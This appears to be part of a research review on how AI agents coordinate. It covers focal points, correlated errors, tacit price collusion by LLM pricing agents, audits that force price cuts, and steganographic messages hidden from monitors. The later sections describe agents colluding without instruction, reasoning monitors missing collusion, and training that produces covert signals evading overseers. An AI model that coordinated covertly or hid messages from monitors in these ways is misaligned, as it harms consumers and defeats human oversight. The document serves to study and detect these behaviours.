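People and models can each agree among themselves and still disagree with each other. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people, 14 from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham, and shuffled the options between runs. When told only to pick an option, a mixed pool of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models agreed more than people did. When told to match a partner, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

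The largest gaps between people and models came from three Nottingham questions. When choosing among five times of the week, people trying to match overwhelmingly picked Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. People favoured Florida from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. When choosing among five things to win, people picked money and reached a normalised index of 4.33 out of 5. The models more often picked chocolate, and trying to match didn't raise their score, which was 2.71 when they tried and 2.8 when they were merely picking.

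The published results conflict on whether restricting the pool to one model family closes the gap between models and people in Nottingham. According to the main text, people do better, but in an appendix table three Llama models average 2.50 and people average 2.18.

Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two GPT-oss models and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then took the first option on the list. Because the researchers had shuffled the lists, two runs that did this could easily choose different options. Longer reasoning can also lead models to find too many options that stand out for different reasons. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. With high reasoning effort and instructions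 to think like a local, the larger GPT-oss model often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league.

Those instructions were still the most effective prompt overall. They placed the model in Nottingham, paired it with a person from the city, and had it choose what the two of them would want as locals. The models then chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74 on that question. Across all the questions, they matched or surpassed people. The prompt changed both the cultural cue and the description of the partner, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

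The prompt failed on the Florida question. A different prompt, which recommended choosing the option least like the others, led the models to Ontario, the only Canadian province on the list. They then scored 2.86, close to the 2.88 that people had reached by choosing Florida, but a model and a person would nearly always have given different answers. Aharon and colleagues measured this problem by pooling people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. With the basic prompt, the normalised matching index was lower for the pool than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

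Shuffling a list of options doesn't remove every focal point. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a game in which agents score by choosing the same one of ten names. Copies of five models matched in all of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, copies took between 75 and 129 interactions to settle on a convention, but they settled on the same name as before, so something about the name besides its position influenced their choice. The causes are harder to separate outside the laboratory. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) found that OpenAI's evaluation agents named pages on a public wiki after parts of their common prompt, but could not tell whether the agents had reasoned about focal points or had chosen alike simply because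 they were similar.

### When copies have to choose differently

The similarity that helps copies match hurts them when they need to choose differently, for example when two buyers would exhaust a supplier's stock if both chose it. Two copies with identical instructions and no randomness always make the same choice, so they never spread out. Two agents that each choose uniformly at random among *n* options differ with probability 1 − 1/*n*, which is close to 1 when *n* is large.

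Copies of the same model in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues agreed 27% of the time when told to differ. They knew enough answers to do better. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%. When told only to differ, the models mostly reasoned their way to an obscure answer, and two copies looking for an obscure city, for example, can choose the same one. Models trained to reason at length were better at differing than the others, but the others improved significantly when told that they faced a copy.

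Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, compared both kinds of task in about 53,000 one-round games. They told each of 13 models that its counterparts ran the same model. A score of 0 means the agents did as well together as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 means the best joint outcome, and −1 means the worst joint outcome. In one of the games, both players want to match but prefer different options. If they match, one receives 3 and the other 2. If they randomise independently, as in the symmetric equilibrium, they average 1.2 each.

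Two copies of a model usually did well when the best outcome required both to choose the same action. The small open-weight models varied widely but mostly scored above 0 in such games. When the players had to choose different actions, several of these models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. Size didn't predict success. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the baseline almost everywhere, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the game that rewards different actions.

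Copies that follow the same strategy cannot beat random choice at such a game, so that last score needs an explanation. If each copy chooses option *j* with probability *pⱼ*, the two choose different options with probability 1 − Σ*pⱼ*², which is highest when all options are equally likely. To do better, the copies must follow different strategies. The most likely cue for this is that the experiment labelled one copy Player 1 and the other Player 2. If both know that Player 1 takes the first option and Player 2 the second, they can divide the options without a message. The models in the study by Ballestero and colleagues had no such labels and were about a year older, so their 27% may overstate how often current agents with named roles would collide.

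Larger groups did much worse. Sinishaw and colleagues put the open-weight models into two teams of two or three agents each. The result depended on how many agents in each team chose each action. With two actions, eight of the eleven models scored below the baseline even when the aim was for the teams to make similar choices. With three actions, nearly every model scored below it in nearly every game. A team of three can split between two actions in four ways and among three actions in ten, so each agent has more possibilities to consider. The researchers left the two commercial models out of the team games because of the cost, so it is unknown whether those models share the weakness.

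### Different models, similar mistakes

Agents from different companies may also match because their models have learned similar things. Shared wrong answers are better evidence of this than shared correct ones, since two competent models will agree whenever both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if their errors had been random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

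The same pattern appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, although some of the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of about 0.68 among copies of the same model. By the standard formula, *N* forecasters with error correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone.

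How much of this agreement is excessive depends on what it is compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that questions differ in difficulty, and that this alone makes models succeed and fail together. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two models independently answer 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones correctly. Each is right half the time, so a calculation that ignores difficulty predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 50% of questions. The actual figure is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Kim and colleagues removed part of this effect by looking only at shared wrong answers, but models can still agree because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone.

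An auditor can't treat a match between two companies' models as a coincidence. Two unconnected buyers can place the same order because their models tend to make the same mistake. Replacing one buyer's model with one from a competing developer may therefore reduce the matches by less than the difference in brand suggests.

### Partners who share no convention

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested a task whose good solution depends on a secret, unlike the tasks so far. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, with no penalty for either. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can instead remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, but this takes 5 from the pair's reward, leaving them with 5. Either player can also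 give up for a small reward.

The light can carry the one bit Bob needs only if both players know whether "on" means cat or dog. If Bob is equally likely to read it either way, his guess earns an average of ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, so removing the wall is the better choice when the players have no convention.

Many leading models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each described its own reading as natural. Programs that the models wrote for the same game often relied on alphabetical order, which puts cat before dog in English but *Hund* before *Katze* in German. Some models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so it conveyed nothing. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast scored −0.75 on average and failed 53% of the time. Two copies of GPT-5.2 did better, averaging 4.50, because they usually removed the wall.

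The models did worse when told they were playing a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases without this information, but in only about 5% with it. Instead, it switched the light on for both animals, as if that would be enough to coordinate with a copy. More capable models did not reliably do better. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution that larger ones missed, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. More reasoning effort helped Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 but hurt some smaller models.

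Part of the difficulty is keeping track of what a partner doesn't know. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) tested whether models could settle on the same word when the players had different information. The models did best when both players knew the same things. When the partner lacked some of the information, most failures occurred because at least one player chose a word that made sense only from its own point of view.

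These abilities would let the two buyers settle on a common supplier, and a shared policy could also lead them to interpret the four greetings the same way. Gemini 3 Pro played successfully with itself because both copies interpreted the light the same way, but one copy still needed the light to tell the other about the animal. Similarly, the second buyer would need a channel to learn the broker's tip, however well it could predict the first buyer's habits.

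Agents can also develop a convention through repeated play. Hayler and colleagues extended the game to ten rounds, with coloured levers in place of the animals, so that players could learn from early results how to read the signal. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100, and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. The researchers then tried giving the models a short set of written principles that warned against any signal that could equally mean the opposite. In the single-round game, the principles led both models to remove the wall every time. In the ten-round game, they cut both scores to 50, because the agents kept giving up points for certainty and never developed a code.

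Repetition helped even when the players had no information to share. In another game, two copies of a model tried to choose the same one of five levers. Each copy saw the levers in its own random numbering, so they could not coordinate by choosing the same number. Random choices would match in two of ten rounds on average. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.1 matches and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.2, because once two players match, both can repeat their choice.

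## When do agents that only see each other's prices collude?

Repeated play also lets agents reward or punish each other for earlier choices. Two sellers that see each other's past prices can use this to keep prices high, even if they exchange no information except the prices they post for customers.

### How a threat can hold prices up

Suppose two firms sell similar products. In every period they set their prices at the same moment, and then each sees both prices and its own sales. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market of this kind, and the later experiments with language models reuse it. One unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge *p₁* and *p₂*, the share of potential customers who buy from firm 1 is

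*q₁* = exp[4(2 − *p₁*)] / {exp[4(2 − *p₁*)] + exp[4(2 − *p₂*)] + 1}.

The final 1 accounts for people who buy from neither firm. Firm 1 earns (*p₁* − 1)*q₁* per potential customer, and the profits in the next few paragraphs come from this formula.

The competitive price is the Nash price, at which neither firm can earn more in that period by changing its own price alone. Here it is 1.473, and each firm earns 0.223. At the monopoly price of 1.925, which maximises the firms' combined profit, each firm earns 0.337.

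When both firms charge 1.925, each has a reason to undercut the other. The most profitable cut, to about 1.66, raises a firm's profit to 0.412 for one period, a gain of about 0.07. If the firms competed only once, this incentive would lead both to charge the Nash price of 1.473. When they compete repeatedly, the other firm can respond to a cut by dropping to the Nash price. Once both charge that price, the firm that cut first earns about 0.11 less per period than it did at 1.925.

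Let *g* be the one-period gain, *l* the loss in each later period, and *δ* the discount factor, the weight a firm gives to profit one period later. If a cut sends both firms to the Nash price for good, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*g* ≤ *l* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*), or *δ* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *l*) ≈ 0.4.

Calvano and colleagues set *δ* at 0.95. At that value, even one period of punishment is enough to deter a price cut, since 0.95 × 0.11 is more than 0.07. Neither firm has to announce the threat. Each only needs to expect the other to respond to a cut, and it can learn that from past prices.

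To show where an outcome lies between the two benchmarks, Calvano and colleagues use a profit index,

*Δ* = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

The profit index is 0 at the competitive outcome, 1 at the monopoly outcome, and negative if the firms earn less than they would by competing. The price index applies the same scale to prices. If both firms charge 2.00, for example, each earns 0.333. The profit index is 0.96 and the price index is 1.17, because 2.00 is slightly above the monopoly price and the firms lose very little profit by charging it.

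Neither index shows why prices are high. Many economists call high prices "collusion" only when rewards and punishments sustain them, a narrower meaning than coordination at others' expense. Firms can also overcharge because they have failed to notice that cutting their prices would increase their profits. In the model in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, one firm's faster pricing technology raises every firm's price without any traditional collusive strategy.

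### Learning algorithms and petrol stations

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple algorithms would find the punishing strategy on their own. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how valuable each action has proved in each situation. Their programs chose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' last prices, so each table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The programs first chose at random, then gradually shifted towards the prices that had earned the most. They had no information about demand and no instruction to cooperate.

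The programs ended up with a profit index of 70% to 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. To find out why neither undercut the other, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both carry on as they had learned. The other program typically responded by lowering its own price from the shared 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95% of cases.

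When the programs had no memory, and so could not punish rivals, their profits stayed close to the competitive level. Giving future profits little weight had a similar effect. The index was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The main doubt was whether the result was practical, since at mid-range settings the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had no record of which stations used the software, so they counted a station as an adopter if its pricing changed abruptly in several ways at about the same time. Adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, it raised them only if every station adopted.

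In a summary with the same title, co-authors Clark and Ershov (2023) reported that margins rose by roughly 15% among adopters overall, and by almost 40% in the small markets where all stations had adopted, compared with similar markets where none had. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) had estimated a similar increase for two-station markets (38%) but a much smaller one overall (9%). The researchers identified adopters from three signs in the draft and four in the later version.

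In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software, which is consistent with the software needing time to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. The price data cannot show whether the stations coordinated only through prices. Clark and Ershov point out that competitors may buy the same software, and that a supplier that pools its customers' data could pass information between them. They recommend that authorities take a census of the software to find out.

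### Language models as price setters

Language models don't need 850,000 periods of practice to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, in runs of 300 periods. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate with each other only through their prices.

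Prices settled above the Nash level under both versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to explore and reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The first version led to higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. A firm could easily choose either wording without thinking about collusion.

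Fish and colleagues then tested whether the agents kept prices up because they feared a price war. They reset the market to earlier points, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, and let it set its price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both effects are small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.925, but they show that an agent's notes influenced the price it charged.

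To look for evidence of punishment, the researchers ran a regression that predicted each agent's price from its own last price and its competitor's. Under the first instruction, an increase of 1 in the competitor's last price went with an increase of about 0.10 in the agent's next price. One would expect this pattern if agents rewarded high prices and punished low ones, but also if they never punished, because when a competitor lowers its price, the most profitable price for the current period falls too.

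### Forcing a price cut

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, built an audit to separate the two explanations. They pause a running market and copy it, including each agent's history, its notes, and the random numbers that will drive its later choices. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for a single period. They then let both markets continue and compare the other agent's prices in the two. When Tran and Yu ran the models themselves, copies without a forced price cut gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls. When they called models through OpenAI's servers, such copies agreed in only 23% to 45% of calls, which makes those results noisier but doesn't bias them.

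Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the auditor forces one down to 1.63, a cut of 10%. In the next period, the other firm charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original market. Its response is

(1.81 − 1.63) / (1.81 − 1.63) = 1,

so it has matched the whole cut. If it had charged 1.81 in both, the response would be 0.

A response above 0 doesn't prove punishment, because a firm that cares only about the current period would also lower its price after a competitor's cut. By the demand formula, it would charge about 1.62 when its competitor charges 1.81 and about 1.54 when its competitor charges 1.63, a response of 0.08/0.18, or a little over 0.4. Tran and Yu put this baseline between 0.29 and 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. They count an agent as enforcing high prices if it responds by more than the baseline and the cut isn't profitable for the firm that made it.

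The audit was checked on agents known to punish price cuts. A Qwen3-8B model told to answer any cut by charging the Nash price for a period responded by 1.72 per unit of the cut, and the cheater lost money. Q-learning programs like those of Calvano and colleagues responded by 1.30, and the cheater again lost money.

Another part of the audit multiplies all costs and prices by ten. This is like quoting them in a different currency, so it shouldn't affect how competitive the outcome is. When Tran and Yu tried this on an ordinary Qwen3-8B, its price index fell from 1.86 to 0.98. The agent had been following some rule of thumb about numbers that happened to produce collusive-looking prices.

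### Equal profits, different agents

Tran and Yu used the audit to study what language models learn from reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. They trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different competitors, then had each trained agent play against a copy of itself. The table also includes the Q-learners and GPT-5.2, which they did not train this way.

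| Agent, playing a copy of itself | Profit index | Response per unit of a cut | Does cutting pay? | What lies behind its prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 0.86 | 1.30 | No | Punishment |
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | −1.69 | 0.00 | Yes | Fixed habit |
| Trained against its own copies | 0.10 | 0.00 | Unclear | Fixed habit |
| Trained against a competitor that copies its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes | Learned fear of punishment |
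| Trained against a competitor that keeps undercutting | 0.96 | 1.00 | No | Matching of cuts |
| GPT-5.2, with the set-up of Fish and colleagues | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear | Matching of cuts, but seldom at high prices |

The agent that trained against its own copies learned to charge half a unit above its cost, whatever the other firm did. That price happened to be close to the Nash price. When Tran and Yu multiplied the currency by ten, the agent still added only half a unit, so it charged far too little.

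Training against a competitor that copied its last price taught the agent that any price cut would be matched and would hurt its own profit. It learned to charge 2.00, twice its cost, and never to undercut. But its training partner never cut first, so the agent had no chance to learn how to respond to a competitor that did. When it played a copy of itself, both firms kept their prices high because each had learned to expect punishment for a cut. Neither would actually have punished the other, and a forced 10% cut was profitable.

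Against the undercutting competitor, the agent instead learned to match price cuts. That competitor charged 10% to 25% less than the monopoly price in about half of all periods, and only a costly price war would make it stop, which the agent never learned to wage. When the agent met a copy of itself, it also charged 2.00. This time, when one firm was forced to cut its price by 10%, the other matched the full cut, and the firm that had cut first lost money.

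An auditor could not distinguish these last two pairs by their profits, which were 1.50 and 1.49 times the Nash level, or by their prices, since both pairs charged 2.00 in nearly every period. The regression that Fish and colleagues used would also fail, because it needs prices to vary. The pairs differed in how their agents would have reacted to a price cut. Since no agent ever made one, an auditor had to force a cut to observe the difference.

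The enforcement was also fragile. Of nine training runs against the undercutting competitor, seven produced copies that held prices well above the Nash level, and two produced copies that undercut each other into a price war. A 10% cut lost money in only four of the seven. Small cuts raised profits even when the other firm matched them, because they brought both firms closer to the monopoly price. Under the demand formula, if both firms move from 2.00 to 1.90, each firm's profit rises from 0.333 to 0.337. If both drop to 1.60, it falls to about 0.27.

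The agents failed to learn the price war because they hardly ever tried it. In each run, the agent faced the undercutting competitor's low prices about 40,000 times but responded with a price war only 5 to 23 times, too rarely for training to reinforce it. When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the agent's responses with a price war, the agent learned to wage price wars in all four runs, but in three of those runs it did so only in situations like those where Tran and Yu had forced one. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed thirty times as much experience.

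Tran and Yu also found high profits without enforcement in a simulated financial market where traders earn more jointly if they hold back. After training against copies of itself, Qwen3-0.6B could earn 1.15 times the Nash profit, about as much as a perfect cartel, just by using the number in its prompt as its order size. It didn't respond to a forced deviation, and it traded the same way when alone in the market.

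Among models that had only a prompt and no such training, GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine pricing agents that punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, against a baseline of 0.37, and stopped doing so when its instructions made only the current period count. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, report that their finding of high prices still holds with GPT-5.2. The two studies' runs differed in length, and prices were still falling in two of Tran and Yu's sessions when they stopped at period 100, so the results may differ partly because of when prices were measured.

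An audit that forces a one-period price cut can miss an agent that punishes only large or persistent cheating. The audit also needs a market that somebody can copy, which rules out most deployed agents unless the auditor builds a replica. Except for those from GPT-5.2, the pricing results come from open-weight models, most of them small, so they are weak evidence of how often today's leading models would enforce high prices.

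### Reading the agents' reasoning

Reading what the agents write before they choose a price would be a much easier way to detect collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, examined whether it works. Nine models played the pricing game for 300 rounds with two firms, and eight of them also played it with three. Every firm in a market ran on the same model and wrote out its reasoning in each round.

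The researchers compared the reasoning with the prices in two ways. For the first score, another model listed the cause-and-effect links an agent mentioned, such as "my competitor's price affects my sales", and the researchers used statistical tests to look for the same links in the record of prices and profits. A score of 1 means the two sets of links agree completely. The second score measures the gap between stated and actual intentions by comparing how often the agent used cooperative or competitive language with how often it priced above or below its competitor's last price. A score of 0 means no gap. The table shows six of the models.

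| Model | Profit index, two firms | Profit index, three firms | Match between stated and actual causes | Gap in intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

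(The last two columns are for two firms.)

Across all nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between the profit index and how accurately the models stated the causes of their prices. Inaccurate explanations therefore did not identify the collusive agents. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what drove its prices and still earned more than the Nash profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profits and Llama-3.1 8B the lowest, because it priced below cost, yet their scores for stated causes were almost the same.

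The two-firm profit figures may be too high. Lee and Park list a Nash profit of 0.183 and a monopoly profit of 0.316, but their demand formula and prices give about 0.22 and 0.34. If they calculated the index from the listed figures, two firms at the Nash price would score about 0.3 instead of 0, and the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B would be unremarkable. One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's averages was 1.04, which should be impossible because a score of 1 represents the highest possible joint profit. The three-firm benchmarks fit the formula, and the same four models still score above 0 with three firms, though results varied widely between runs.

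The experiment shows that honest reasoning is not evidence of competitive pricing. This is a narrower conclusion than the paper's subtitle, which says that monitoring the reasoning cannot detect collusion. The experiment doesn't test a monitor that reads the text for plans to cooperate, and Lee and Park accept that such a monitor could have caught the Claude models, which described their cooperative intentions accurately. The measure of intentions is also limited because it classifies a firm as neutral if it charges about the same as its competitor, even if both charge the monopoly price.

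Searching for incriminating words can also mislead, since agents often write about retaliation without retaliating. In Tran and Yu's experiments, open-weight pricing agents mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of responses, but none punished a forced price cut. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of responses and did punish the cut. An agent's text can suggest which strategy to test for, and a forced deviation can then show whether the agent follows it. Lee and Park ran no such test, so the high profit scores they reported could reflect either punishment or habit.

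### Agreement and parallel conduct

Liability under competition law depends mostly on whether the firms agreed. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint cannot rest only on parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reaches somewhat further, to "concerted practices" that fall short of an agreement. But in *Wood Pulp* (1993), the European Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove such a practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

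Two firms are therefore usually within the law if each notices that undercutting is unprofitable. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities have concentrated on communication because it is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price, and because the rules people follow can't be observed. In 2023, they judged that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative would not break the competition statutes of most jurisdictions, even if the software then learned to collude tacitly.

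This legal line resembles the one between messages and no messages, since evidence of communication is often the best evidence of an agreement. The two differ because the legal test concerns what the firms did, whereas the experiments test whether information passed between their agents. Suppose the owners of two shops agree over dinner to install the same pricing program so that neither will undercut the other. The owners have made an agreement even if the programs never exchange a message. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs in more than 20 American lawsuits against RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software, made a related argument that the software was the hub through which competing landlords coordinated.

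Conversely, an agent can send a message without making an unlawful agreement, as when a buyer hides a harmless warning in its greeting. Public statements are harder to classify. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's advice that companies should not publish information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat the information as communication with competitors. A price can also carry a code in its last digits, as some auction bids have.

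Language models make it harder to determine whether firms agreed to collude, because a firm may not know what its own agent is doing. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no, but GPT-4 agents in their experiments priced above the competitive level. Every seller in such a market could have acted in good faith. Fish and colleagues quote 2026 remarks by Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad was describing what the department expects of a compliance programme, not extending the offence to tacit collusion.

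Some economists have proposed that the law should be based on pricing rules instead of communication. Clark and Ershov note that an algorithm's rules, unlike a manager's, are written in its code, where an authority could inspect them. Inspection works less well for a language model, whose pricing rule is not written down anywhere. They also suggest running algorithms through simulated markets and flagging those that punish price cuts. This test needs no access to the code and is close to what Tran and Yu did.

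## How can a message be hidden in text or in actions?

A seller can learn a competitor's habits by watching its prices, but it couldn't learn the broker's tip that way. To pass on a fact the other agent can't guess, an agent needs a detail of its text or actions that it can vary without looking odd, and a partner that knows what the variations mean.

### Formatting, wording and meaning

A message can be hidden in a text's formatting, wording or meaning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that summarises loan applications. Each applicant has one of two nationalities, and each summary conveys which one without naming it.

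A signal in the formatting changes how the text looks but not its content. For example, headings in capitals stand for one nationality and headings in lower case for the other. A signal in the wording is a choice between expressions that mean the same thing, such as "employment" and "job". A signal in the meaning changes what the summary claims. For example, a summary might treat the same degree as a sign of earning power or as overqualification.

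Anwar and colleagues wrote six such codes, two of each kind, and trained a Qwen model on finished examples of each. The model then had to predict the loan decision from a summary. The researchers designed the data so that the decision depended entirely on nationality, and the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. The model predicted every decision correctly with all six codes. A language model can therefore learn to write and read all three kinds of signal, although this one didn't have to invent any.

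An overseer needs different methods to find signals in formatting, wording and meaning. A program can list the heading styles in a batch of summaries or count how often each synonym appears. Telling a slanted judgement from an honest one is much harder, because every summary has to select and weigh facts. A faithful rewording can remove a signal in the formatting or wording, but it has to preserve one in the meaning.

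Some codes can be read by a model that never learned them. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model to write positive summaries of applicants of one nationality and negative summaries of applicants of the other, with a penalty for naming the nationality. Given the summary, the trained model and the original model both predicted the loan decision correctly 88% of the time. The original model served as a sentinel, a trusted agent that is as capable as the suspected receiver but has not learned the code. Since the sentinel did just as well, the summaries contained no hidden message about the decision. However, Anwar and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues on the same task, a model first used tone in this way and, much later in training, switched to a code that an untrained model could not read.

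### What a reader of the text can find

An overseer who has only the text can look for departures from ordinary writing. The cryptographer Christian Cachin turned this idea into a criterion. A hidden signal is secure to the extent that texts containing it have the same distribution as innocent texts, meaning that each possible text is about as likely to come from one source as from the other. The criterion measures the difference by relative entropy,

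*D* = Σ *P*(*z*) log₂[*P*(*z*)/*Q*(*z*)],

where *P*(*z*) is the probability that an innocent sender writes the text *z*, and *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a sender with a hidden message does. *D* is zero if the two distributions match exactly and grows as they diverge.

In the supplier example, the tip is equally likely to name any of the four suppliers, so over many weeks the coded lorry notes use each greeting a quarter of the time. Suppose an innocent agent would open 70% of its notes with a favourite greeting and 10% with each of the others. *D* is then about 0.64 bits per note. In forty notes, the manager would expect the favourite about 28 times but find it only about 10 times, a difference that is easy to notice.

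Now suppose that an innocent agent would also use the four greetings equally often and in no particular order. *D* is then zero, and the manager could read a thousand notes and find nothing, although each greeting conveys two bits about the tip. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008) analyses codes that meet this condition, which no statistical test of the text can detect. Cryptographers also use a weaker standard, which requires only that no test with realistic computing power can detect the code.

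The greeting still depends on the tip, so an experimenter who sets the tip at random will soon see the pattern. Cachin's criterion covers only the text, not how the text relates to what the sender knew or what the receiver did.

Imitating ordinary text limits how much a sender can convey. If the agent kept using one greeting 70% of the time, its greetings could carry at most about 1.36 bits per note on average, compared with 2 bits if it used all four equally often. But natural language offers far more choices than four greetings, so this limit gives an overseer little protection.

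The criterion is also hard to apply to AI agents, because the overseer has to know what innocent text looks like. Anwar and colleagues point out that this requirement is circular for models' written reasoning, since collecting innocent samples requires already knowing which samples hide nothing. Samples from another model may not help, because ordinary reasoning varies with the model and its training. In practice, researchers often ask a second model whether a text looks suspicious or illegible, but this check can miss coded text that looks normal and flag strange phrases that are harmless by-products of training.

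### How training can produce hidden signals

In 2024, Motwani and colleagues applied these ideas in a threat model for groups of AI agents. The agents exchange messages over several channels, and a monitor reads all of them. A stronger monitor can also inspect the agents' internal states, and an active one can change messages or insert its own. The researchers tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and found that hidden signalling improved with model size. Pairs of GPT-4 agents coordinated without alerting an overseer about 26% of the time. They concluded that models at the time could not use advanced techniques, and that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk.

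That reassurance applied to models that are now several generations old, and Motwani and colleagues warned that the abilities were improving fast. Their tests also mostly measured what models could do when asked. Later work has shown that training can produce hidden signalling that nobody asked for.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to show language models hiding messages in text without being told to. A sender model wrote text for a receiver model while an overseer checked it. The labels in the dataset were biased, so the pair could earn more reward if the sender conveyed sensitive demographic information. The researchers did not intend the reward to encourage hidden messages.

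Suppose a dataset has two equally large groups of people. In one group 70% of the labels are positive, in the other 30% are, and nothing else helps predict them. A receiver that doesn't know a person's group will be right half the time. One bit identifying the group raises that to 70%. Rewarding correct predictions therefore also rewards conveying that bit, and if the overseer objects to mentioning the group openly, conveying it subtly earns a higher reward.

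Mathew and colleagues used two training methods. In the gradient-based method, an algorithm adjusted the models' internal weights to increase the reward. In the in-context method, the weights stayed fixed, and a model read the results of earlier attempts in its prompt and proposed a better strategy. Both methods led to hidden signalling, which persisted when another model paraphrased the sender's text.

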